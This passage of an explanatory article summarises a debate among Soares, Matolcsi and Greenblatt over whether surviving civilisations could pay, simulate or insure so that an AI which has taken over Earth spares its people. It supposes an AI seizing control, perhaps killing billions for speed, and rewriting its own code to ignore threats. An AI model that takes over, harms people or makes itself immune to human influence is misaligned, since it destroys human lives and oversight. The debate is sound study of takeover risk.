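This is a good reason to doubt that the share of winners is so small on average. But the average includes worlds where the outcome is still open, and Soares replied that those are the worlds where his work matters. In a world that is already doomed, an extra week may change nothing. He also said he meant 2^−75 as the point where winners no longer have the resources to buy a star, not as an estimate. He guessed that saving a doomed Earth now would take more than 75 coincidences, but very likely fewer if the coincidences could start 50 years ago.

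### Winners from further back

Including branches that split off earlier therefore adds more winners. If we count those that split off decades ago, branches with a billionth of the total weight might succeed even if Earth's present course is hopeless. If those winners used a millionth of their universe for rescues, they could offer the equivalent of about 1.5 million stars for each losing branch, adjusted for weight. That would be more than enough to trade for one planet, but not for a year's delay.

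However, winners in branches that split off earlier have less reason to help. People in a branch that split off last year remember the same friends and have the same children as the losers, but a civilisation that split off in the 1880s contains different people and has a vast number of other lost populations to consider.

Soares added that distant winners would not know whom to pay for. They could imagine far more plausible histories than there are branches with appreciable weight, so most of their payments would go to AIs that never existed. He compared this to gas once squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas today, but almost impossible to pick one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

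Matolcsi answered with a simpler case. Suppose there are only two AIs, one in the real world and one in a simulation run by aliens. The AIs have different goals, and their worlds look nothing alike, but neither can tell which world is real. If an AI that spares a planet loses one planet in the real world but gains ten in the simulation, both AIs should spare one. The real planet survives even though the aliens knew nothing about the AI that controlled it. An AI knows no better than the winners which histories are real, so unfamiliar details in its world do not show that the world is real.

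They could not agree on this, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges would side with him. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that his own argument was wrong. He accepted that winners could also wait until a real, nearby alien civilisation was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their test.

Soares then argued that this makes the simulation unnecessary. Aliens who meet an AI could offer it one star for the people it had conquered, if it had kept them alive or saved a record of their minds, and then give those people a star of their own. He expects more rescues through such sales than through trade between branches. The buyers might be kind, but they might also want humans for strange purposes. He also conceded that he had been wrong to treat aliens who buy people because of an implicit agreement as a negligible group.

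### Insurance between civilisations

The agreement Soares had in mind resembles mutual insurance. Greenblatt imagined three planets whose inhabitants each have a 50% chance of losing control to an AI. They would all give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid being killed. If the planets' fates are independent and the winners pay for the losers, everyone survives as long as at least one planet wins. Each planet's chance of survival then rises from 50% to

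1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%.

The planets do not have to communicate before the danger arrives. Each can adopt a policy of rescuing others if it wins, in the hope that others who reason the same way will rescue it if it loses. In the comments on his post, Matolcsi said he would now put more emphasis on this kind of insurance, in which civilisations agree to rescue one another before they know how likely they are to succeed, and those that turn out to be skilled or lucky provide the rescue. He still thinks most people do better to think about the simulations.

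The gain depends on how closely the planets' fates are linked. If the three planets share a fate half the time and have independent fates otherwise, each has about a 69% chance of survival. If they always share a fate, that chance stays at 50%. Soares thinks failures may be very closely linked, because building a safe AI could require a level of competence that no civilisation like ours has.

A larger pool could work even if more of its members failed. Greenblatt guesses that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would keep control. If only 0.1% did, each winner would have to rescue 999 losers. If each rescue took 1 in 100 million of a universe, the total would be about 1 in 100,000, well within the thousandth that the three planets were willing to give up. The estimate of 0.1% therefore matters more than the exact amount each rescue takes, and nobody has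 any data on the true success rate.

Soares also objects that the insurance would be on poor terms. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy people to join an insurance pool. They might help him out of charity, but they have no reason to insure him. Competent civilisations could likewise examine their own prospects before joining and stay out, leaving a pool of mostly doomed civilisations in which the few winners face enormous bills.

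Greenblatt replied that civilisations should choose the policy they would have wanted before they knew their odds, just as a ten-year-old might sensibly join the pool before anyone knows who will smoke. Soares answered that this is like a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print, and that a competent civilisation would be suspicious of it. He added that such a civilisation could spend its insurance budget better, for example on protecting itself against rebels who might launch a dangerous AI.

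The outcome depends on whether the winners follow the earlier policy after they learn that they no longer need the insurance. They should under some theories of rational choice but not others, and nobody knows which theory an advanced civilisation would follow. Greenblatt guessed that such insurance had a 35% chance of making a difference, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of the danger, provided that most of the possible rescues would not already happen out of simple kindness.

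### Would the winners keep their promise?

Winners may decide they have better uses for their planets. Someone who values every extra planet equally should refuse to give up ten planets to save one in a branch of equal weight. Soares also guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make giving planets away even less attractive.

Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for anyone who values planets that way. He wants it because saving the people he knows matters more to him than adding ten planets to an already enormous total. He also points out that a few people could pay for everyone's rescue. If all 8 billion people alive today shared the universe equally, 80 of them would together own one hundred-millionth of it. According to the table, that is about the break-even price of a year's delay if humanity wins in half the branches.

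But a pledge made today cannot bind people who have already survived. One commenter compared it to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books. Another, Buck, advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the plan, because promises to unknown parties could expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi partly agreed, and now intends to honor the pledge if it requires giving up only a small fraction of the universe and no new reason against it appears.

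The winners' promise is worth less to the AI if it doubts they will keep it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, a promise of ten planets is worth five. The AI should then spare the Earth only if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is more than 1/6, instead of 1/11.

### Would the AI listen?

An AI might also ignore the offer. Critics of Nelson's plan suggested that, before looking at the outside world, a hostile AI could change its own code to ignore threats, so that threatening it would gain nothing. Matolcsi tried to avoid this by leaving even an AI that refuses better off than if the winners had never created it. Soares replied that the plan is still a threat to an AI that cares mainly about the experiences of its own copies, and that a sensible AI would ignore it.

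Other simulators could make competing offers. The AI that takes over could later run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks people would offer more because they have a special reason to want the Earth, but this assumes that the AI receiving the offers considers humans the most likely simulators. An AI that obeyed every simulator it imagined could also lose everything to whoever made the largest promise, as in Pascal's mugging.

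Matolcsi takes seriously the possibility that the AI will not care about any of this and will kill everyone. Even if it accepted the deal, it might kill billions of people while taking over, because speed could be worth far more to it than ten planets. He presents the plan as an extra source of hope and says preventing a takeover should still come first.

### Paying for one's own other branches

Later posts that link to Matolcsi's include *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* and *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover*, both from February 2026. Another, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* (2025), raises a question that affects the case for splitting the timeline.

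Suppose the danger in the earlier example of the funder with two plans is an AI takeover. The first plan has a 60% chance of being the one that works, so if the funder backs it outright, there is a 40% chance that every branch loses and nobody is left to arrange a rescue. If a quantum generator instead chooses the second plan in 1% of the weight, at least 1% of the weight is certain to win. According to the table, those winners could secure the Earth's survival in all the other branches by giving up a little over a millionth of their universe, even if each rescue meant a year's delay.

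Without trade, this draw slightly lowers the average surviving weight. With trade, it could raise the chance that Earth's people survive in nearly every branch from 60% to almost 100%, although AIs would still control most of the universe in the losing branches. This makes randomising much more attractive, but only if the winners would carry out their side of the trade and the AIs in the losing branches would expect them to.
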